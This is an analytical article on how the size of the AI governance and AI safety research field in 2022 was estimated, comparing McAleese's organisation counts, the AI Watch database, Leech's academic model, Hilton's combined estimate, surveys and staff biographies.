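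**Stale records**, whether web pages or databases, can make the count too high if they still list people who have left, or too low if they lack recent recruits. The AI Watch database has no end date for 6,172 of its 9,061 recorded positions, which makes former staff hard to distinguish from current ones. In a fast-growing field, missing recruits are probably the greater problem. McAleese estimated that DeepMind's safety team had 30 people, but a commenter in 2025 thought it had more than 40. McAleese accepted that he could be underestimating DeepMind and Anthropic because both had grown rapidly.

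**Missing organisations** lower the total. The list that Mauricio criticised lacked Rethink Priorities and Open Philanthropy, whose 13 people made up 15% of the final count. In November 2022 a commenter, jskatt, could not find GovAI in AI Watch, although GovAI was one of the larger organisations in McAleese's table. Later additions may change the total less, because the best-known organisations tend to be added first. After publishing his 2025 count, McAleese raised the number of non-technical organisations from 45 to 49, but the total rose only from 489 to 500 FTE.

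A commenter on the 2025 count estimated that the true number of people was probably 50% to 100% higher than the count. He noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years kept rising. The 2022 model implied fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2025 model implied more than 100. If each new count finds people who had already been in the field for years, the current count must be missing people too. The same correction would raise the 2022 governance figure from 86 to between 129 and 172.

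That correction is probably too large, because part of the apparent undercount came from a change in the model. McAleese replied that the later list did include more organisations, but that he had also changed how he estimated their past staff. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown steadily since its foundation. In 2025 he assumed that it had always had its current number of staff, so the model counted 30 safety researchers at DeepMind from 2010 onwards. McAleese agreed with another commenter, who remembered the field in 2015 and would have guessed 30 people at most, that the resulting figure of about 50 for that year was too high.

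**Academics outside the listed organisations** are also missing from the count, which makes it too low, and their number is the hardest to estimate. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a forum post by technicalities, modelled how much academics in neighbouring fields contribute to AI safety and concluded that their contribution was at least of the same order as that of effective altruists. The writer was confident that it was substantial but had little confidence in the exact figures, which came from many rough guesses. The post covers AI safety in general, so it can't be used to derive a number for governance. But legal scholars and political scientists also study how to control dangerous technologies, and most of them work in ordinary university departments.

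Overcounts are easier to find than omissions. Anyone can check a staff page and see that an institute has three researchers rather than ten, but finding a missing academic means searching places the compiler did not think of. After a round of public corrections, the remaining errors are therefore more likely to be omissions, at least under a fixed definition of the field. This is a reason to expect the true number to be somewhat above 86. A stricter definition, which Mauricio wanted, would lower the total.

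### Staff at listed organisations, or the whole field

An academic at the Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that McAleese's 2025 count missed people at institutions without an AI safety label. More broadly, he objected that McAleese had counted the people working at AI safety organisations and presented the total as the size of the field. Some employees of these organisations do other work, but he expected the researchers missed elsewhere to outnumber them, at least in academic technical research, which he knew best. He also thought the list lacked many Chinese groups, including some that explicitly described themselves as working on AI safety.

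He could check the row for his own centre, and estimated 18 FTE where McAleese had put 10. In 2022, the complaint had been that McAleese's figure for the same centre was several times too high. The centre may have changed in the three years between the two disputes, but they show how far off an outside estimate can be in either direction.

McAleese agreed with the main objection. He said that he was using staff at AI safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field, and that he might add a category for people working elsewhere. He said he had used Gemini Deep Research, Google's AI research tool, to find organisations, and had then visited their websites to estimate their staff. He described his final figure for each organisation as "an intuitive guess" based on its team page, its LinkedIn page and its published work. He also acknowledged that large numbers of company staff who worked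 on safety only some of the time could add significantly to the true FTE.

The academic proposed describing the number as what it measured. For 2022, that would mean reporting 76 FTE at twelve named organisations, plus a guess of 10 for everyone else. Insiders can improve the first figure by correcting individual rows, but the second requires a different method because those corrections don't show how many people work outside the twelve organisations.

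## How 80,000 Hours combined three estimates

McAleese's list of organisations did not cover people who worked elsewhere. In late 2022 Hilton combined the estimate based on that list with two others, one from a database of people in AI safety and one that included university researchers in neighbouring fields. He adjusted all three to his own definition, which covers only time spent directly on existential risk, and split each into technical safety and governance.

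| Source of the estimate | Governance FTE (90% interval) | Technical FTE (90% interval) | Total | Share in governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch database | 151 (51–359) | 196 (76–536) | 347 | 44% |
| Leech's estimate, adapted | 100 (48–268) | 580 (125–1,848) | 680 | 15% |
| McAleese's count, adapted | 81 (36–193) | 267 (110–552) | 348 | 23% |

The totals from AI Watch and McAleese differ by only one person, but the AI Watch estimate has nearly twice as many people in governance. The total adapted from Gavin Leech is almost twice as large as either because its technical figure is much higher.

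### The AI Watch database

Issa Rice started AI Watch in October 2017. Each record links a person to an organisation, with start and end dates where Rice and his contributors could find them. On AI Watch's *About* page, Rice says he had no firm criteria for including people. He looked for people who had published something original on AI safety, whether an academic paper or a substantial blog comment, and people whose names often came up in discussions. He included office managers at safety organisations and left out funders.

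For each organisation, Hilton looked at how many staff the database listed, both in total and in 2022, and how many of them were researchers. He then estimated how many FTE at each organisation worked directly on existential risk. His estimates for governance and strategy added up to 151 FTE.

Hilton had to decide for himself which organisations did governance work, because the records in Rice's database rarely distinguished it from technical work. In a copy from June 2024, a year and a half after Hilton's count, 8,928 of the 9,061 positions have no subject label. Among the others, 49 are labelled "technical research", one "policy" and one "strategy".

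He also had to decide how much of each organisation to count. When an organisation worked on several catastrophic risks, or was trying to build very advanced AI, Rice tried to add only the people who worked on AI safety. If he could not identify them, he added everyone. The June 2024 copy lists 170 people at CSET, 363 at OpenAI and 64 at the Future of Life Institute, while McAleese's final governance table lists 10, 10 and 4. The long lists also include former staff and advisers. Hilton would have counted 17 people at CSET if he had judged a tenth of those listed to be relevant, or 34 if he had judged a fifth to be. Lists this long may explain why AI Watch produced the highest of the three governance figures.

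Some people appear twice. CSET's list includes both "Saif M. Khan" and "Saif Khan", and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's list has both "Jaan Tallinn" and "Jan Tallinn". Others stay in the database long after leaving their organization. The Future of Life Institute's list still includes Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018, along with the actor Morgan Freeman. Hilton would have known not to count Hawking, but could have mistakenly counted an analyst who had changed jobs in 2020, because Rice found end dates hard to trace and omitted many of them.

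Rice thought the people missing from the site were mostly independent researchers, former employees and interns. For governance, whole organisations are missing from the 2024 copy, which has no entry for the Centre for the Governance of AI or for Rethink Priorities. Together, these two account for 18 of the 86 people in McAleese's table. Hilton knew the database could count too many people or too few, and the upper end of his governance interval is seven times the lower end.

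### Leech's treatment of academics

Gavin Leech, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as technicalities, published his estimate in 2020 to argue that the usual headcounts left out a large contribution from universities. His "EA safety" category covered explicit AI safety work by independent researchers and at places such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. He thought that perhaps a third of this work took place at universities. He counted that third only under "EA safety", not as academic work, to avoid double counting.

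The lists Leech could find of people in EA safety differed widely. He counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and knew 37 of them to be full-time. An annual review of the research covered about 110 people who had published in 2019. AI Watch had 778 names, but Leech warned that many of them were inactive or worked on existential risk in general. He built one model that began with everyone in effective altruism and narrowed the group by interest in AI risk, direct work and share of time, and he also attempted a headcount.

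For the rest of academia, he began with an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 computer scientists working on AI, and then calculated the share of their work that was relevant:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of academic AI work that makes systems more capable, and S is the share on short-term safety, such as stopping an image classifier from failing on blurred photographs. CS is the share of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety. SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety.

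Suppose, purely for illustration, that C is 90%, S is 2%, CS is 5% and SL is 10%. The relevant share is then:

(0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.02 × 0.1) = 0.0065

In a field of 90,000 people, that would be equivalent to 585 researchers. SL multiplies both terms, so raising it from 10% to 20% would double the estimate to 1,170. Leech wrote that none of these fractions was obvious.

He then discounted adjacent academic work by 80%, assuming it was that much less effective than work aimed explicitly at the problem. This would reduce the 585 people in the example to 117. Several readers thought the discount should be larger. One commenter on Leech's post guessed that EA safety accounted for about 70% of the work when weighted by value, and thought that research by people trying to do something else would probably not help much with the core problems. Another could imagine a loss of anywhere from 10%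 to 98% when researchers did not have existential risk in mind, which would leave between 527 and 12 people in the example.

This disagreement matters less for a headcount than for Leech's argument. An FTE measures time, so an academic who spends a whole year on a relevant question is one FTE however useful the results are. Hilton says he adapted Leech's figures for the proportion of computer science work that was relevant, and he does not mention the discount. Using the proportion alone is better for counting people, but it is still hard to say what "relevant" means for someone who has never thought about existential risk.

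Leech's model needed a larger change to estimate governance work, because he had left out all non-technical academics. He thought it plausible that social scientists deserved a smaller discount than computer scientists, since their work depends less on the details of current machine learning. Hilton sorted Leech's organisations into technical safety and governance, and made his own estimate of relevant academic work outside computer science. The resulting governance figure of 100 therefore depends a good deal on Hilton's judgement, although the method is named after Leech.

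Surprisingly, this figure is lower than the 151 from AI Watch, which did not try to cover academia as a whole. Hilton may have judged that few lawyers and political scientists worked directly on existential risk. The list of organisations was also about two years old and would have lacked newer institutes unless he added them.

Leech later reviewed his own post and concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound", which is a reason to be careful with the adapted figure of 580 for technical research (interval 125 to 1,848).

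### McAleese's count as an input

Hilton adjusted the categories in McAleese's table to match his other two estimates. This lowered governance from 86 to 81 and technical research from 277 to 267. Moving organisations from one category to the other would have left the total unchanged, but it fell by 15, so Hilton must also have left some people out or worked from slightly different figures.

His interval for governance, 36 to 193, is close to McAleese's own range of 41 to 203, which is based on the assumption that errors in the estimates for different organisations mostly go in the same direction.

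### The geometric mean

Hilton averaged the three estimates using the geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product. This treats errors as ratios. For example, the geometric mean of 50 and 200 is 100, which is twice the lower number and half the higher one. Their ordinary average is 125, which is two and a half times the lower number but only about 40% below the higher one. The geometric mean suits a guess about the size of a field, which is about as likely to be double the true number as half of it.

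For governance, the calculation is:

∛(151 × 100 × 81) ≈ 107

For technical research it is:

∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312

Together they total 419 people, 74% of whom did technical work. This matches the published statement that around 400 people worked directly on the problem and about three quarters of them did technical research. The familiar figure of 100 for governance is a quarter of the rounded 400.

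The choice of average hardly affects the governance estimate, for which the ordinary mean is 111 and the middle value is 100. It matters more for technical research, where the ordinary mean is 348 and the middle value is 267, because Leech's 580 is so far above the other two estimates. Ordinary means would have given a total of 458, which Hilton might well have rounded to 450 or 500.

The geometric mean also gives each estimate equal weight, although Hilton was much less certain of some than of others. Giving more weight to the estimates with narrower intervals lowers the combined figures to about 276 people in technical research and 104 in governance, for a total of 380, which still rounds to 400. Leaving out one estimate at a time has a larger effect.

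| Estimates included | Governance | Technical | Share in technical research |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 107 | 312 | 74% |
| Without AI Watch | 90 | 394 | 81% |
| Without Leech | 111 | 229 | 67% |
| Without McAleese | 123 | 337 | 73% |

Dropping any one of the three estimates Hilton combined leaves the governance figure between 90 and 123. Because the estimates overlap a good deal, this supports a number near 100 less strongly than it would if they were independent.

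### How far the estimates are independent

Hilton published a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000 for the total but no combined interval for governance alone. Readers can calculate one from the governance intervals in his post by assuming, as he did, that the distributions were approximately lognormal.

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. A lognormal quantity is never negative and has a long tail of high values, which is reasonable for a headcount that might be three times the estimate. The middle of a lognormal interval is the geometric mean of its two ends. For the AI Watch estimate of governance, that is √(51 × 359) ≈ 135, and the interval extends by a factor of 2.65 in each direction. The factor is 2.36 for the Leech estimate and 2.32 for the McAleese estimate.

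Hilton's published means do not fit these curves exactly. The mean of a lognormal distribution is always above its median, but the Leech estimate for governance has a mean of 100 and a median of 113. This has little effect on the combined estimate, because averaging the three medians gives 109 and averaging the means gives 107.

Combining the widths requires the natural logarithms of the three factors, which are 0.98, 0.86 and 0.84. If the errors in the estimates are independent, they partly cancel out, and the combined width is:

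√(0.98² + 0.86² + 0.84²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.52

This corresponds to a factor of about 1.7 on either side of 109, or a range of roughly 65 to 180. If the estimates all err together, averaging them cancels nothing:

(0.98 + 0.86 + 0.84) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.89

The factor is then about 2.4, and the range is roughly 45 to 265. The geometric means of the three lower ends and of the three upper ends give the same range.

The narrower range implies too much confidence, because the three estimates are not independent. Nine of the twelve named organisations in McAleese's governance table also appear in AI Watch, and they account for 53 of his 86 people. OpenAI and DeepMind are also on Leech's list. If all three estimates include 20 people from an institute where only five work on existential risk, averaging them does not reduce the error. Hilton also applied a single definition to all three estimates and made many of the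 judgements himself, so any error in those judgements affects all three.

Some errors affect only one of the estimates. A duplicate name in AI Watch doesn't change McAleese's count, and a bad guess about academics changes only the Leech estimate. The true range therefore lies between the two extremes. If the correlation between each pair of estimates were 0.5, the range would be about 50 to 225.

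One can also treat the estimates as rival opinions, each with a one-in-three chance of being the right one to use. Agreement between them then does not narrow the range, and the 90% interval is about 43 to 286, slightly wider than the one for fully shared errors. The overlap between the lists makes the wider ranges more believable, and 50 to 225 is a better single interval for governance than 65 to 180.

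Hilton's published interval for the total, 200 to 1,000, suggests that he did not assume the three estimates were fully independent. Repeating the calculation for technical research and adding the ends of the two ranges gives about 220 to 715 if the estimates are independent and 145 to 1,080 if their errors are fully shared. His interval is wider than the first range and narrower than the second, and it may also include some allowance for different definitions.

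### From 300 to 400

Hilton published his total of 300 on 29 August 2022, and less than four months later 80,000 Hours replaced it with 400. The governance figure stayed at 100.

Hilton's inputs support his description of the change as a better estimate. The technical figure without Leech's estimate is 229, and the governance figure is 111. The total is about 340, two thirds of it technical, which is close to what he had published in August. Most of the increase therefore came from adding a method that counted academics in computer science, which would have raised the number even if nobody had joined the field.

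Hilton's August estimate also relied on AI Watch and put about 100 people in strategy, policy and advocacy. When he went through the database again more carefully a few months later, he arrived at 151. That increase of about half gives some idea of how much judgement the database requires. Averaging his new figure with the two lower estimates brought the governance total back down to 107.

The two published totals therefore cannot show how fast the field grew in 2022, though they do not rule out growth. A few new governance posts that autumn would have affected the total far less than the change in method did.

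### The estimate for complementary roles

Hilton also estimated that about 800 people worked in complementary roles, such as operations and management. He used only AI Watch for this estimate. He selected organisations with enough information about their researchers and divided the number of researchers at each by its total staff in 2022. He then used the average of these ratios to estimate how many support staff there were for the people in direct work. The mean estimate was 770, with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357.

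An interval this wide contains almost no information. Its upper end is more than a thousand times its lower end. The lower end, two support staff worldwide, is impossible in practice because McAleese had found two at AI Impacts alone, which would leave none for any other organisation.

The width comes largely from the way the calculation works. If there are 419 people in direct work and they make up a share p of all staff, the number of support staff is:

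419 × (1 ÷ p − 1)

| Share of staff in direct work | Support staff |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1,676 |
| 35% | 778 |
| 50% | 419 |
| 80% | 105 |
| 95% | 22 |

Hilton's mean of 770 corresponds to a share of about 35%. Small changes in the share change the estimate a lot, and the share varied widely between organisations. He also assumed that the share was normally distributed. A share cannot exceed 100%, but a wide normal curve gives some probability to values near or above that limit, where the number of support staff drops to zero or becomes negative. This is probably why the lower end is as low as 2.

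AI Watch is also a poor source for this ratio. When Rice could not identify a company's safety staff, he added everyone, so the recorded staff of an AI company may include salespeople and product engineers. Counting them would overstate the number of support staff, because they do not support safety work in any useful sense. However, Hilton's profile also lists journalism and "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) as complementary roles, and most people who do either would not appear on a safety organisation's staff list.

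Hilton did not divide the 800 between governance and technical safety. Assigning a quarter of them, or 200, to governance would assume that a policy institute needs the same ratio of support staff as a technical laboratory, and there is no reason to think it does. It is safest to treat the number of people who supported governance work in 2022 as unknown.

### Why Hilton stopped after two days

Hilton stopped after about two days, partly because he did not expect a better number to change anyone's decision. He also thought the data had large errors that more work could not easily reduce. Even a much longer study would have required subjective judgements about who counted. He expected that he had made some mistakes in the calculation, but thought they were small compared with the uncertainty in the data and hoped that errors would roughly cancel out.

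The first reason is convincing when applied to the total. In a comment on the post, a reader called Sanjay asked how many people should be working on the problem, because the profile did not make clear whether 80,000 Hours wanted the field to grow from 400 people to 500 or to 500,000. McAleese replied in October 2025 that a few thousand FTE seemed the minimum, judging by the resources similar problems had needed. If he is right, the field was several times too small whether it had 300 people or 400.

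Hilton was too pessimistic about the data, at least for governance. Readers of McAleese's post had corrected rows for Epoch, Leverhulme and several other organisations within days by reporting what they knew. Hilton published his spreadsheet and asked for feedback, but he could also have written to the few organisations that contributed most to the uncertainty. One reply from CSET about how its researchers divided their time could have improved all three estimates.

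Errors also cannot cancel out when every list omits the same people, such as the civil servants and legislative staff whom none of Hilton's three sources was designed to find.

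## Checking the count against surveys and researcher profiles

Searching for individuals might find people whose employers were missing from Hilton's and McAleese's lists of organisations. Sources include surveys of invited experts, academics' profiles, which they labelled by subject themselves, and answers that members of the effective altruism movement gave about their work. Each covers a different group, and none was designed to measure the size of the governance field.

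### The Rethink Priorities survey

In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people it had reason to believe were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, the part of the field motivated by AI's effects on the very long-term future. Of these, 107 (47%) replied. Open Philanthropy commissioned the project.

The survey was run between McAleese's count and Hilton's revised total, so its timing suits a comparison with both. In a comment on the results, someone at Rethink Priorities, apparently one of the people who ran the survey, regretted that it came before ChatGPT, which had changed what governance work there was to do. The early date is an advantage for a headcount of the field in 2022.

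The questions were about strategy. Respondents said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than reducing the risk of an AI accident but broader than a single project. They also gave their overall plan for managing very powerful AI, their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe, and the date by which they expected such AI to exist. A foundation's grant officer or a technical researcher who follows policy could answer all of this without doing any governance work, and an academic who spends one afternoon a week on the subject could answer it too.

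Rethink Priorities selected people for what they knew, so the figure of 229 is not a headcount. It is not an upper bound either, because Rethink Priorities could invite only people it had heard of. That probably excluded, for example, a civil servant drafting AI rules in a ministry with no links to the movement. MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) announced the results and gave the numbers of invitations and replies, but no breakdown by job. They put their findings in a separate folder with a policy on sharing the information. In July 2023, MichaelA opened the folder to anyone with the link but kept the policy in place.

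Two further numbers would turn the invitations into an estimate: the share of invitees who worked in the field, and the share of the field that received an invitation. The size of the field is then:

field = 229 × share of invitees in the field ÷ share of the field invited

The shares in this table are invented to show how much they matter.

| Invitees who worked in the field | 90% of the field invited | 70% invited | 50% invited |
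|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76 | 98 | 137 |
| 50% | 127 | 164 | 229 |
| 70% | 178 | 229 | 321 |

The results range from 76 to 321, so the survey is compatible with most of the range that Hilton and McAleese had considered. It would be evidence against a much larger field of, say, a thousand people only if Rethink Priorities knew most of the people in that field.

In another survey, *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked specialists which safety and governance practices AI companies should adopt. They invited 92 people and received 51 replies. They chose people by their publications and their roles at relevant organisations, and also considered who was likely to be available and willing. Thirty-three respondents agreed to be named. Three had links to Open Philanthropy, and several others, including Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, did technical safety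 research. The list also included two people at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and one at Berkeley's AI Security Initiative. McAleese's governance table for 2022 has no row for either organisation. Counting everyone on the list could therefore overstate the size of the governance field, but the list could also reveal people McAleese missed.

Rethink Priorities' survey received 107 replies, which by coincidence equals the 107 FTE implied by Hilton's three governance estimates. The number of replies depends on the response rate, and the 55% rate that Schuett and colleagues achieved would have produced 127.

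### Google Scholar profiles

McAleese based the "Other" row of his governance table on a search of Google Scholar, where academics can label their profiles with their research interests. In 2022 he found about 45 profiles labelled "AI governance", about 8 of which belonged to researchers outside his listed organisations.

Researchers choose these labels themselves, and nobody checks that they fit a particular definition. A business professor who studies how banks comply with AI rules can use the same label as someone who studies treaties on dangerous AI. The labels also don't show how much time someone spends on the subject. A law professor who writes one article a year on AI governance can have the same label as a full-time researcher, and researchers may leave a label on their profile after moving to another subject.

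The search also misses many people. McAleese searched for one phrase, but researchers may describe their field as "AI policy", "AI safety" or "international security" instead. Company policy staff, lobbyists and officials may have no profile at all. If 8 of the 45 people worked outside the organisations McAleese had listed, at most 37 worked at those organisations, where he had counted 76 FTE. The search therefore missed about half of the staff he had already counted, and it may have missed a similar share of the people working elsewhere.

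### Surveys of the effective altruism movement

The EA Survey, a regular survey of people in effective altruism, comes closer to asking about jobs. In 2019 it asked which cause areas respondents were currently working on. In its report on careers, Rethink Charity found that AI risk was among the most common answers. The report's description of this category includes studying or researching a cause as well as working on it, so the answers probably include students whom Hilton would have excluded. The report gives no separate figure for AI governance.

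80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimated a headcount from the 2019 answers. Respondents could name several areas, so 80,000 Hours rescaled the answers to add up to 100%. Among respondents who rated their engagement with the movement at 5 out of 5, AI received 18%. 80,000 Hours applied this share to about 2,300 people to estimate that 430 worked on AI.

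The rescaling counts every answer equally, even though someone who names both AI and movement building may spend four days a week on one and one day on the other. The base of 2,300 was also wrong. In October 2021, 80,000 Hours added a note that it included people who rated their engagement at 4 as well as those at 5. Rethink Priorities had estimated about 1,140 people at level 5 alone, and 18% of that is 205. The figure of 430 still works for the wider group, because 80,000 Hours had briefly checked the answers at level 4 and found them very similar to those at level 5.

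Hilton's estimate puts a quarter of the field in governance. Applying that share to these totals gives about 108 people out of 430, or 51 out of 205. The first result is close to his figure of 100 in governance, but the agreement is partly circular because the share comes from the same estimate. Both results also describe 2019 and leave out everyone outside the movement.

*EA Survey 2022*, by Sleegers and Moss, asked 3,567 respondents about their main strategies for having an impact through their careers. About 21% chose research, 20% were still deciding, and fewer than 10% (under 357 people, if everyone answered) chose government and policy. That last group was spread across causes from animal welfare to pandemics. The figures cannot be scaled to an AI governance total because they show neither a respondent's cause nor whether the respondent already had a job in the chosen area. An AI governance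 researcher at a university could have chosen "research", and a student who only hoped to enter government one day could have chosen "government and policy".

The 2022 survey and a 2023 supplement did include questions about causes. The *EA Survey* report on cause prioritisation explains that respondents rated the causes and, in the supplement, said what share of resources each should receive. These answers record respondents' opinions rather than what they work on, so someone who thinks AI risk deserves half of all resources may be a doctor.

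It would be better to ask respondents how many days a week they spend on AI governance. Their answers would give the total FTE among respondents, but calculating the FTE for the whole field would also require an estimate of how many governance workers did not take the survey. That number can be estimated from the overlap between two lists of people.

### Estimating the people on neither list

Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. For people, two lists of names take the place of the two catches. If the first list has n₁ people, the second has n₂, and m people appear on both, the estimated total is:

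N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In an invented example, one list has 100 people, another has 60, and 40 people are on both. The first list therefore contains two thirds of the people on the second. If it also contains two thirds of the whole field, the field has 100 × 60 / 40 = 150 people. The two lists together contain 120 different people, so 30 are on neither.

The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. This is rarely true in a small field. People who attend the same conferences and post on the same forums are easy for anyone compiling a list to find, so they tend to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

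Suppose a field of 200 people has 100 who are well connected and 100 who are not. The first list includes 80 of the connected people and 20 of the others. The second includes 50 and 10. If the lists are otherwise independent, 40 connected people and 2 of the others will appear on both, and the formula gives 100 × 60 / 42 ≈ 143, which is more than a quarter below the true total. If neither list included any of the less connected people, the formula would estimate only the number of connected people, however many others there were.

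Other errors push the estimate up. If a compiler fails to match two versions of the same name, the overlap shrinks. With 36 matches instead of 40, the first example gives 167 people instead of 150. Including people from outside the field also raises the estimate. If the 20 people who appeared only on the second list were all technical researchers, removing them would lower the estimate from 150 to 100.

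Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* used overlap in this way to estimate the size of the whole movement. In a poll of a chat group shared by three effective altruism organisations, 11 of 28 people (39%) said they had taken the survey. Respondents who belonged to the movement's online forum equalled 40% of its active accounts, and those in local groups equalled 43% of the regular attendance organisers reported. Rethink Priorities concluded that the survey had reached about 40% of highly engaged people. The survey had 926 respondents at engagement levels 4 and 5, which gave an estimated total of 926 / 0.4 = 2,315 highly engaged people.

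The poll included only 28 people, so sampling error alone allows a response rate from about 21% to 57%, which corresponds to between 1,600 and 4,400 highly engaged people if no other evidence is used. The estimate also depends on the comparison group. Members of Giving What We Can, who pledge part of their income to charity, had a response rate of only 19% in the 2018 survey, which would raise the total to about 4,800. Rethink Priorities rejected this comparison because many pledgers were probably not involved in the movement. That is a good reason, but the groups it preferred were especially likely to see the survey, so 2,315 could be too low.

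Neither Hilton nor McAleese published a two-list estimate for AI governance, but a crude one can be made using McAleese's 76 FTE at twelve named organisations as the first list. The second list can be either the Scholar profiles or the 33 named respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey. Using the profiles means assuming that everyone except the 8 outsiders, 37 people in all, worked at the twelve organisations. Of the 33 survey respondents, 17 gave an affiliation with one of those organisations. Eleven of the 17 were at DeepMind, where governance and technical staff are hard to tell apart, so the last row leaves DeepMind out of both lists.

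| Second list | People on second list | At McAleese's organisations | Estimated field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholar profiles labelled "AI governance" | 45 | 37 | 92 |
| Named respondents to Schuett and colleagues | 33 | 17 | 148 |
| The same respondents, without DeepMind | 22 | 6 | 242, plus DeepMind |

These numbers are too rough to replace the published counts. They mix full-time equivalents with headcounts, and they assume that McAleese counted everyone on the second list who worked at one of his organisations. The higher estimates treat all 16 respondents from elsewhere as part of the field, including a Harvard law professor and a Berkeley computer scientist. If only 8 belonged, the estimate of 148 would fall to 112. The people who selected experts for the survey worked at GovAI, which is in McAleese's table, and this shared network biases the estimates downward.

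All three estimates are above McAleese's total of 86, but this is weak evidence of an undercount, since the formula can never give less than the 76 on the first list. The lowest estimate, 92, depends on a generous reading of his Scholar check. He may have set aside some of the 45 profiles as irrelevant, in which case fewer than 37 of their owners worked at the organisations he listed and the estimate would be higher.

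A more reliable estimate needs two lists of names compiled under the same definition. Rethink Priorities has the names of the 229 people it invited to its survey in 2022. It could remove those who did not work on governance, compare the rest with the staff of McAleese's organisations at the time, and publish only the totals to keep respondents anonymous. The estimate would still be more likely too low than too high, because both lists would probably omit officials with no links to effective altruism.

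## Seniority and prior government experience

Neither Hilton nor McAleese divided the 2022–2023 workforce by seniority or government service, and no other published count seems to either. Both counted a director and a research assistant who worked full-time on the problem as one FTE each. Anyone can use public biographies to work out what share of a particular group is senior or has worked in government. In 2023, hiring managers described the people they wanted but did not estimate how many the field already had.

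### Rules for sorting biographies

To make such a split, a researcher would take an organisation's staff page from the period, find each person's biography, and mark each person as meeting a rule, not meeting it or unclear. The unclear cases make the result a range. If 4 of 20 people clearly worked in government and the biographies of 6 others don't give enough detail to tell, the share is between 20% and 50%.

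"Senior" can be defined by years of work (say, five), by leading a team, or by job title. Counting years is fairer to specialists who manage nobody, but biographies rarely give dates. The leadership test is easier to apply, though at a small institute someone may lead a project with no other members. Job titles are the easiest to check but the least reliable, because each organisation decides what "senior" means.

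Government experience could mean only paid posts, or it could include fellowships, secondments and advice. Jess Whittlestone joined the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) when it was growing from two founders to a planned six people by summer 2022. She counts as having government experience only if advice is included, because her biography mentions expert advice to several government departments, including the UK's Office for AI, but no government job.

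80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* counts work for a state legislature or an election campaign as useful experience because it provides a network and knowledge of institutions that are hard to get otherwise. That is sensible career advice, but a headcount should record campaign work separately because a campaign worker may never have drafted a regulation. 80,000 Hours also lists relevant degrees and expert jobs as common routes into government policy work, which means many people who enter it have never worked in government before.

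### Two organisations

GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* lists 25 people, 17 in research and 8 in other roles, with a short biography of each. The list dates from May 2024, about twenty months after McAleese's count, so it shows how the rules work but does not measure the 2022 workforce. The table applies the rules to the 17 people in research. Within each group, each row also counts the people in the row above.

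| Rule | People | Share of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seniority** | | |
| Leads the organisation or a team | 2 | 12% |
| Or leads a workstream or subject area | 6 | 35% |
| Or has "senior" in the job title | 7 | 41% |
| **Government experience** | | |
| Held a paid job in a national government | 3 | 18% |
| Or went on secondment to one | 4 | 24% |
| Or clerked for a court | 5 | 29% |
| Or advised a government or worked with one on a project | 9 | 53% |

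Fourteen of the 17 biographies give too few dates to show whether the person meets the five-year rule. Ben Garfinkel, the director, meets it because he had already spent five years at GovAI when he wrote its review of 2021. Two others are professors whose careers are surely long enough. The share with at least five years of work could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 100%.

The choice of whom to include matters as much as the rules. Nine of the 17 were Research Scholars, the most junior group, who hold one-year visiting positions. All three people who had held paid government jobs were scholars: a former US diplomat, a former adviser to ministers at the UK Treasury and a lawyer who had worked for the German government. Excluding the scholars leaves eight researchers, seven of whom had senior titles and none of whom had held a paid government job.

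Some people gained government experience after they entered the field. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's head of policy, was seconded to the UK Cabinet Office in 2022. Ben Clifford, one of the scholars, worked with the UK government on its AI Safety Summit while he was at GovAI. GovAI also seconded other staff to a British ministry in 2023 but did not report how many. Only experience gained before entering the field shows where it recruited its people.

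A list from 2024 is also weak evidence of who worked at GovAI in 2022. People in one-year posts in May 2024 were probably not there in September 2022, and excluding them would remove every paid government job from the table. The list also omits people who had left by 2024. Garfinkel's review named four people, including himself, who were in charge of the organisation or its main functions at the end of 2021, and two of them are not on the 2024 list.

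Later pages are even more misleading. GovAI's 2026 *Team* page lists John Halstead as director of research, though he was a scholar two years earlier. It also lists Jade Leung, who helped found GovAI, as an affiliate. It describes her as chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and an adviser to the prime minister, roles she took after working at OpenAI. Using that biography to classify her in 2022 would be a mistake, because the institute did not exist yet.

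AI Impacts grew from two full-time staff to seven during 2022, counting one person it was still hiring in December (Stewart and Grace, 2022). The seven were a director, a lead researcher, three research analysts, a research assistant and an operations lead. Two of them (29%) were senior if only those who directed the organisation or its research count, and three (43%) if the operations lead is included.

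At the start of 2022, the only two staff members were the future director and lead researcher, so the senior share was 100%. It fell to 29% within a year, although both of them stayed. The senior share of a whole field will also fall if the field grows by hiring beginners, and in small organisations the exact month of the count can matter more than the definition of "senior". The announcement lists job titles but not earlier careers, so it can't be used to measure government experience.

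These shares come from two organisations, neither of which is representative of the field. GovAI trains newcomers, which raises its share of junior researchers. Think tanks in Washington probably employ more former officials than a research group such as AI Impacts. A usable estimate for 2022 would need staff biographies from all twelve organisations in McAleese's governance table, and would still miss the officials his table left out.

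### Hiring managers' impressions

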